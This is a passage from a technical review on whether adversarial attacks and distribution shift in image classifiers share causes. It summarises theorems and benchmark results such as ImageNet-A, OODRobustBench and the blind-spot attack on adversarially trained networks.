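A perturbation that works on a whole environment must use patterns that many images share. Another model might well learn the same patterns, but Xin and colleagues' theory involves only one model.

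### Transformations chosen in advance

*Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) describes shifts as transformations of the images, such as rotations or added patches, instead of by a distance between distributions. The goal is to find a classifier with a low error rate under the worst transformation in a given set.

The adversary here must choose one transformation before seeing the test images. Suppose one transformation fools a classifier only on image A, and another fools it only on image B. An adversary who can choose a transformation for each image causes errors on both, while one who must use the same transformation on both causes only one error.

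Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner who minimises the worst error on the training set will, with high probability, come within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case error that any classifier in its family can achieve. The number of training images it needs is proportional to

$$\frac{V+\log(1/\theta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\theta$ is again the probability of failure. $V$ is the VC dimension of the classifiers combined with the transformations, meaning the largest number of points that such combinations can label in every possible way. If all the transformations are linear and the classifier begins with a linear layer, as most neural networks do, adding the transformations doesn't increase $V$. The reason is simple. A linear transformation followed by a linear layer is just another linear layer.

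The guarantee is relative to the best available classifier, which will do badly if one of the transformations erases the object. The number of images is also discouragingly high for large networks. With $V$ at one million and $\epsilon$ at 1%, the formula gives ten billion before any constant factor.

This framework suits transfer attacks better than direct ones. Once an attacker has trained a surrogate and fixed the attack's settings, the attack is a rule that turns each image into a perturbed image without using the victim model. The rule can use the surrogate's own prediction in place of the correct label. In principle, a defender could train against the worst such rule across all plausible surrogates. The theorem would then limit how often any of those surrogates' attacks succeed.

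Shared training data would make this harder. The proof requires a set of transformations that doesn't depend on the victim's training sample, but a surrogate trained on some of the same images produces a rule that depends on that sample. The defender would have to expand the set to include the rules that surrogates could learn from any possible sample, which could greatly increase $V$. This is one reason data overlap might matter, although Montasser and colleagues don't apply their framework to surrogates.

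### Attacks that transfer and knowledge that transfers

In *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that if attacks transfer between two models, what one model has learned should also be useful for the other's task, and vice versa. They measure this usefulness by freezing a model, adding a linear layer on top and training only that layer for the new task.

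They use two measures of how well attacks transfer, both between 0 and 1. The first, $\alpha_1$, is the average change that a transferred attack causes in the victim's output, divided by the change that a direct attack of the same size causes. If both models have a single output and the attack is small, $\alpha_1$ is the absolute value of their gradient similarity.

The second, $\alpha_2$, measures whether the two models' outputs change in consistently related directions. For each image, let $u$ be the direction in which the attack moves the surrogate's output, and $v$ the direction in which it moves the victim's. Then

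$$\alpha_2=\lVert\mathbb{E}[u\,v^\top]\rVert_F,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The second measure is necessary because attacks can transfer perfectly between models that have learned different things. Liang and colleagues give the example of one model that computes $x^2$ and another that computes $x^2$ for positive inputs and $-x^2$ for negative ones. With inputs between -1 and 1, any small change that affects one model strongly affects the other just as strongly, so $\alpha_1$ is 1. But the outputs move in the same direction for positive inputs and in opposite directions for negative ones, so $\alpha_2$ is 0, and no linear layer can turn one model into the other. If all the inputs are positive, the models are identical and both measures are 1.

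The proof has three steps:

1. The transfer of attacks determines how closely a linear layer on one model can match the other model's gradients. This is an exact result for very small perturbations, but it uses the strongest attack, the strongest attack perpendicular to that one, and so on. The measures $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ include only the first attack in this series.
2. If the gradients match, the outputs roughly match too, and the reverse. This requires the difference between the models to be smooth, and it allows the data distribution to shift a little between the two comparisons.
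3. If the outputs match those of a reference model trained on the new task, the adapted model will do nearly as well on the true labels. The error in this step is at most the error of the reference model.

The second step is the weakest for images. Suppose the outputs of two CIFAR-10 models have a root-mean-square difference of 0.01, and the gradient of the difference between their outputs changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The theorem still allows their gradients to differ by as much as 16, because the bound grows with the number of values in the image. So even when two models have nearly the same outputs, the theorem may not guarantee that attacks will transfer between them.

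The full argument works for attacks computed on the reference model and sent to the model whose knowledge is being reused. For attacks computed on the reused model and sent to the reference model, the connection may be only a one-way implication, depending on how many outputs each model has.

In the first experiment, Liang and colleagues trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 and adapted each to STL-10, a similar set of photographs. They computed attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on STL-10. The two ResNets adapted best, with accuracies of 76.6% and 77.9%, and had the highest values of $\alpha_1$, 0.54 and 0.61. The other three architectures had accuracies between 28.3% and 55.1% and values of $\alpha_1$ between 0.32 and 0.35.

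This fits the theory, but architecture could explain it just as well. Attacks generated on a ResNet tend to transfer best to other ResNets, which are also better classifiers than the older designs in the comparison. With a budget of 2/255, the simple network LeNet had a slightly higher $\alpha_1$ than ResNet-50 (0.21 against 0.20), although it adapted much worse.

The second image experiment avoids this problem and tests overlap more directly. Liang and colleagues trained five ResNet-18 surrogates on parts of CIFAR-10 with different proportions of animals and vehicles. The victim was another ResNet-18, trained only on the vehicles in STL-10. In the table, similarity is the paper's measure of how closely each surrogate's mix of classes matched the victim's.

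| Similarity | Accuracy after adapting to the victim's task | $\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0% | 0.310 | 0.146 |
| 25% | 45.7% | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| 50% | 59.1% | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| 75% | 71.6% | 0.337 | 0.312 |
| 100% | 81.8% | 0.358 | 0.357 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that surrogates with more useful knowledge produce more transferable attacks. The averages do rise together, but accuracy nearly doubled while $\alpha_1$ rose by only 15%. The surrogate with the least similar classes still had 87% of the effect of the best-matched one. The paper also reports almost no linear correlation (-0.06) between $\alpha_1$ and the loss after adaptation. Since the five averages would give a strong correlation, this figure presumably comes from more detailed and noisier data.

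The direction measure changed more, doubling between 0% and 25% similarity and then showing no clear trend. Perhaps a surrogate without vehicle classes can still disturb the victim's output but has little consistent influence on which way the output moves. If so, a mismatch in classes should hurt targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. The experiment can't confirm this because $\alpha_1$ measures the size of the change in the output, and a large change may still leave the label correct. Random noise also changes the output, so without a noise baseline it is hard to say how much of the 0.310 comes from the attack's pattern.

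### Could a theory predict the effect of overlap?

The theory of Liang and colleagues roughly suggests that attacks should transfer better when the surrogate's classes are more useful for the victim's task. But their theorems have no term for this overlap between the classes and the task. To use the theorems, we would have to train both models and measure how similar they are, and by then we could test the attack directly. The gradient-based bound by Yang and colleagues has the same limitation, because gradient similarity is one of its inputs.

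A theorem by Yi and colleagues does contain a quantity that depends on class overlap. If a pre-trained model has an average loss of at most $\eta$ on every distribution close to its training distribution, its loss near a new distribution is at most $\eta+2M\,\mathrm{TV}$. Here $M$ is the largest possible loss, and TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose two models each learn five equally common classes, and pictures of a shared class come from the same distribution. The TV between their training distributions is 0.2 if they share four classes and 0.6 if they share two. At 0.6 the bound is useless because it exceeds $M$.

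This distance doesn't depend on data overlap, since it is 0 even for two random halves of one dataset, which share no examples. The theorem also bounds the loss of a single model on new data and includes no second model to attack.

A simple linear calculation shows what a prediction about data overlap might look like. Suppose two linear classifiers each learn the correct weights plus an error caused by their particular training images. Let $R$ be the average squared length of this error divided by the squared length of the correct weights, and let $q$ be the data overlap. If each image contributes a small independent part of the error, the shared images contribute the same part to both models, and the gradient similarity is about

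$$S\approx\frac{1+qR}{1+R}.$$

| Size of the error, $R$ | No shared images | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 1 |

The error shrinks as the training sets grow, so sharing images should matter a lot for small datasets and very little for large ones. This agrees with the overlap results of Richards and colleagues and with the medical experiments on small training sets, though the explanation came after both sets of results.

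The calculation leaves out most of the complications of neural networks. It gives a similarity of 1 when two models share all their images, far above the average of 0.141 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 pair. The formula would also have to account for random starting weights, architecture, and differences in classes. But its main prediction is easy to test by training pairs of networks of one architecture at several dataset sizes, varying the share of common images at each size, and checking whether gradient similarity depends less on overlap as the datasets grow.

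## Do the two kinds of failure go together in practice?

The two kinds of failure go together only partly in practice. If adversarial examples and out-of-distribution errors share a cause, as several of the theories above suggest, then natural photographs that fool one model should fool others, and training against one kind of failure should reduce the other. Photographs chosen to fool one model did fool others, but this may only mean that some photographs are hard to classify. Adversarial training improves accuracy on many corrupted images but usually lowers it on new photographs, and the robustness it provides shrinks under distribution shift.

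### Photographs that fool many models

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, a test set of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 networks mislabel. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They discarded every picture that either of two ResNet-50s labelled correctly in any of ten crops, or whose correct class received a probability above 15%. They then picked clear photographs from the rest by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the automatic filter and 80 entered the final set of 7,500 images.

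Ordinary classifiers label at least 90% of the usual ImageNet photographs of these classes correctly, and the researchers estimate that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A. Other models did far worse:

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on about 14 million images | 11.4% |
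| Res2Net-50, a modified ResNet | 14.6% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

These figures date from 2021 or earlier, and models trained on web data have since closed most of the gap. OpenAI reported 77.1% for CLIP in 2021, and in 2022 Google reported 90.2%, about the human score, for a similar model, CoCa. The photographs came from public websites, so some may have been in those models' training data.

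CLIP models are still easy to attack. The single perturbation in *X-Transfer Attacks* removed about three quarters of their accuracy. So a large improvement on hard natural images has not brought a similar improvement against small perturbations, which is evidence against a single cause for both kinds of failure.

### Why shared errors are weaker evidence than transfer

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the models have shared weaknesses. That is probably true, but models can also fail on the same images simply because those images are hard. Suppose 90% of images are easy and every model labels 99.5% of them correctly, while 10% are hard and every model labels 10% of those correctly. Suppose also that two models' errors are independent within each group. Each model is then about 91% accurate overall. But nearly all the images that the first model gets wrong are hard, so the second model's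 accuracy on the images the first model gets wrong is only 14%.

A computed perturbation is better evidence of what caused an error than a photograph in ImageNet-A, because the photograph has no clean version for comparison. When the victim model labels the clean image correctly and the perturbed one incorrectly, the perturbation caused the error. Shuffling the perturbation's pixels can then show whether its pattern mattered.

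The two kinds of error also transfer differently between architectures. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which most perturbations transferred only within one family of models, but their own photographs fooled every family they tested. We would expect this if the photographs were hard to classify for reasons that don't depend much on a network's design.

There is also some evidence for shared shortcuts. After looking through tens of thousands of candidate pictures, the researchers noticed that classifiers associated snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. Gilmer and Hendrycks blame superficial patterns of this kind for both failures, but we can't tell from this observation how many of the shared errors they cause.

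### How far models agree under shift

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on familiar and shifted data. On many shifts, accuracy on the familiar test set predicted accuracy on the shifted one almost perfectly. The relation explained 99.7% of the variance for CIFAR-10.2 and 99.0% for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog. Networks trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10's training images followed the same relation as networks trained on all of them.

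Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. So *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured agreement, the share of images to which two models give the same label, right or wrong. For neural networks, agreement on familiar data predicted agreement on shifted data along a line with nearly the same slope as the line for accuracy. The slopes below are calculated after a transformation that stretches out values near 0% and 100%.

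| Shifted data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Variance explained, accuracy | Variance explained, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.83 | 0.87 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Later satellite images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Tissue from another hospital | 0.37 | 0.38 | 26.3% | 22.6% |

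This implies that networks share more errors than they would by chance. Earlier work cited by Baek and colleagues found that when two networks have the same design but different random seeds, their rate of agreement is often close to their accuracy. If the two lines coincide, the same should hold under shift. Suppose both networks are 80% accurate on shifted images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of images. To agree on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 10%.

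If different models ranked images similarly by difficulty, that would explain much of this. Baek and colleagues describe a theory which assumes that a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. That assumption fits the ImageNet-A results in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020). Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rose steeply among more accurate ones.

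The hospital data are an exception. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on tissue from a new one. So models trained on the same data don't necessarily fail in the same way.

### Adversarial training and corrupted images

Yi and colleagues found that adversarial training often helps on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) report 75.2% accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at the strongest corruption level. They give no result for ordinary training, so the nearest baseline is the 57.8% that Yi and colleagues measured for an ordinarily trained ResNet-34, a somewhat larger network.

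Adversarial training seems to help most where an ordinary network does very badly. In the 2026 experiments by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, an ordinary network scored 81.9% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than one given standard adversarial training. The ordinary network may have scored so well because the tests included milder corruptions or because it was better trained.

Wang and colleagues also tested several newer methods. Their own method, Generalist-T, trains three copies of a network, one on clean images and two against attacks with different norms, and regularly averages the copies' weights. MSD trains one network against several norms at once. The table gives results for ResNet-18.

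| Training | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Share of CIFAR-100 accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 75.2% | 60.1% | 41.4% | 69% |
| TRADES, a common variant | 75.1% | 60.2% | 44.2% | 73% |
| MSD | 45.8% | 58.3% | 23.0% | 39% |
| Generalist-T | 77.8% | 62.7% | 49.1% | 78% |

Generalist-T's advantage is larger on corrupted CIFAR-100 images than on clean ones, so higher clean accuracy explains only part of its gain on corrupted images. The MSD result suggests that resisting more kinds of attack doesn't automatically help with corruptions. But MSD's results are erratic, with scores of 48.0% using ResNet-18 and 85.8% using a larger network on a related CIFAR-10 test, so the way the researchers ran it may partly explain its result on corruptions.

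On ImageNet, the benefit mostly disappears. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets and found that accuracy on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, was a roughly constant fraction of clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so it lowers corrupted accuracy too. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 76%, compared with 64.0% for the adversarially trained one in *Generalist++*. That is a relative drop of about 16%, and if the fraction stayed constant, accuracy on corrupted images would fall by the same proportion.

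### Does training against corruptions stop attacks?

Training against corruptions gives little protection from standard attacks. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared CARD-Deck, which ranked first on a public leaderboard for corrupted images, with an adversarially trained ResNet-18. "Shifted" results are averaged over corruptions and newly collected photographs, and the attacks used a budget of 8/255.

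| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% |

The model that handled shift better had almost no resistance to attack. This is compatible with Ford and colleagues' flat-boundary formula, because if training on noise moved the boundary only slightly, an attack with a budget of 8/255 could still reach it almost every time.

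### Adversarial training and new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including several natural shifts. They wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy, since a more accurate model usually does better on shifted images too. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the shifted images, but it has lost 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

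They therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard model's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that curve:

$$\rho=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

Relative robustness, $\tau$, is simply the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention produces. A useful intervention should make both positive.

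Adversarial training did best on shifts between neighbouring video frames. The test scored each model on the frame it handled worst among about 20 similar frames from each clip. Adversarially trained models lost less accuracy than expected, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary ResNet-50s, because their accuracy was lower before the shift. Their average relative robustness was -8.5 points on the first dataset and -0.7 on the second.

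This is also the natural shift that most resembles an attack, since the changes are small and the model is scored on the worst one. On newly collected photographs, the clearest gains in effective robustness were only about 2 points, and came from some of the models trained on much more data. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy slightly on ImageNet-A, and by about 6 to 7 points on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 in the 2026 experiments. These results match the guarantee from distributionally robust optimisation, which covers small changes to each image but not a new collection of photographs.

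### Greater reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues offer a reason why adversarial training can make some shifts worse. They study a linear model that predicts a number from core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with it. With weights $\theta$, root-mean-square error $\sigma_\theta$ and an attack budget $\varepsilon$, the average squared error under the worst attack is

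$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2,$$

where $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2$. Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small norm $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$. For an L2 attack this norm is the length of the weight vector, and for an L∞ attack it is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Take one core feature, the object, and one spurious feature, the background, which always match in the training data. The following weights then make identical predictions:

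| Weight on object | Weight on background | Norm for L2 attacks | Norm for L∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.33, if background values are three times as large | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Using both the object and the background makes the model more robust to an L2 attack, because the attacker has to divide the perturbation budget between them. Under an L∞ attack, using both helps only if the background values are larger, so that the same perturbation disturbs them less. In both cases, the model becomes more dependent on the background, which may not match the object in other data.

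The 20 ResNets mostly behaved this way. One test used images of objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class or from random classes. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy more for nine of the ten networks trained against L2 attacks, and for five of the ten trained against L∞ attacks, than for the ordinary networks. One ResNet-50 trained against large L2 perturbations lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On pictures of waterbirds and land birds with swapped backgrounds, all ten L2 networks and six of the ten L∞ networks had larger accuracy gaps than the ordinary ones.

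Accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of household photographs, also fell more than the loss of clean accuracy would predict. ObjectNet varies viewpoint and rotation as well as background, so the pasted-background test is better evidence about backgrounds. That test is also stronger evidence than the attribution maps in *Defense That Attacks*, which suggested that adversarially trained models rely less on backgrounds.

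The researchers think their results are in tension with the view that spurious correlations cause adversarial vulnerability, although they accept that different spurious features may be involved. For example, a small perturbation can easily reverse a faint texture but not a large expanse of water. The water is a robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' terms, even though it misleads a classifier when a waterbird stands in a wood. Adversarial training discourages the use of features that are easy to perturb, which aren't necessarily the ones that fail in new places.

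### The blind-spot attack

The robustness that adversarial training provides can disappear after a small natural change to the image. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. They slightly altered the contrast and brightness of MNIST digits by replacing each pixel value $x$, which ranged from -0.5 to 0.5, with $\alpha x+\beta$. They then attacked the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released.

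They counted an attack as successful if it changed no pixel by more than 0.3, the limit used in training. They also applied a stricter limit of $0.3\alpha$ to allow for the lower contrast. The table gives the resulting background value on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| α | β | Accuracy before attack | Background value | Success, limit of 0.3 | Success, stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
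| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 0 | 9.7% | – |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 0.05 | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 0.10 | 93.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.10 | 94.9% | 52.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 0.20 | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.15 | 98.6% | 82.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 0.30 | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The changes left ordinary accuracy intact but nearly eliminated the network's robustness. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the altered digits lie in blind spots, regions that the training images cover poorly. Their measurements give this explanation only limited support. The distance from the altered digits to the nearest training images, measured in a network's internal features, was almost the same as for unaltered digits.

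Attack success seems to depend on the brightest shade the attacker can give the background, which is the background value plus the attack limit. Success is 9.7% when that shade is 0.30, 15.2% at 0.32, 52.3% at 0.34 and 75.2% at 0.35, and across all 13 results it never falls as the shade gets brighter. The results on Fashion-MNIST follow almost the same pattern. The MNIST network probably learned to treat anything up to about 0.3 as black, which is all its training required, and the contrast change and the attack together make the background brighter than that. This fits the suggestion by Ford and colleagues that the network thresholds its input.

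Results on photographs are harder to explain this way. Attacks on an adversarially trained network succeeded more often on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images that were further from their nearest training images. That fits the blind-spot account, but unusual images may also be closer to the decision boundary for other reasons.

### Adversarial robustness under 23 shifts

*OODRobustBench* is the broadest test of whether adversarial robustness holds under distribution shift. Li and colleagues evaluated 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained, on 15 corruptions and eight newly collected or otherwise different test sets. They attacked the shifted images with the kind of perturbation each model had been trained against. The classes stayed the same, whereas Richards and colleagues varied class overlap and found that hardened victim models did somewhat worse as it fell.

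These shifts reduced accuracy under attack by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against L2 attacks and 27 points for ImageNet models. The table shows the most and least robust CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main comparison.

| | Most robust | Least robust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar images | 93.2% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy, shifted images | 76.0% | 64.9% |
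| Accuracy under attack, familiar images | 70.7% | 43.3% |
| Accuracy under attack, shifted images | 44.4% | 25.3% |

Lower ordinary accuracy accounts for only part of the loss in accuracy under attack. On familiar images, the most robust model kept 76% of its correct answers when attacked. If it had kept the same share on shifted images, its accuracy under attack would have been about 58% instead of 44.4%. A likely reason is that a shift moves many images closer to a decision boundary without taking them across it, so a smaller perturbation is enough to cause an error.

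Li and colleagues warn of diminishing returns because more robust models lose more percentage points of accuracy under attack. But the most robust model also started with higher accuracy, and it kept 63% of that accuracy under attack, compared with 58% for the least robust model.

For most shifts, robustness on shifted images rose almost linearly with robustness on familiar ones. Extending the line suggests that even with perfect robustness on familiar images, a CIFAR-10 model would reach only 66% under shift, and an ImageNet model only 43%. These limits are guesses about models far more robust than any tested, and the line may not stay straight. Some tested models already depart from it. With one training method, HAT, robustness fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average drop of 9.

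Lee and Chung (2025) report newer results on the benchmark in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*. They train a small student network to imitate a large robust teacher, and give more weight to images on which perturbations made against the student also affect the teacher. The table compares their ResNet-18 student with students trained by two earlier methods on CIFAR-10.

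| Method | Accuracy under attack, familiar images | Accuracy under attack, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.8% | 25.9% |
| IGDM | 44.8% | 30.4% |
| Lee and Chung's method | 50.4% | 35.4% |

These figures are comparable only with each other. Without an attack, Lee and Chung's student scored 74.5% on shifted images, ten points more than Li and colleagues' ResNet-18, although the two models had almost the same clean accuracy. The two groups may have averaged the shifts differently. In the newer study, all three students lost about 15 points under shift. The best student led ARD by 9.6 points on familiar images and 9.5 on shifted ones, so almost all of its extra robustness carried over.
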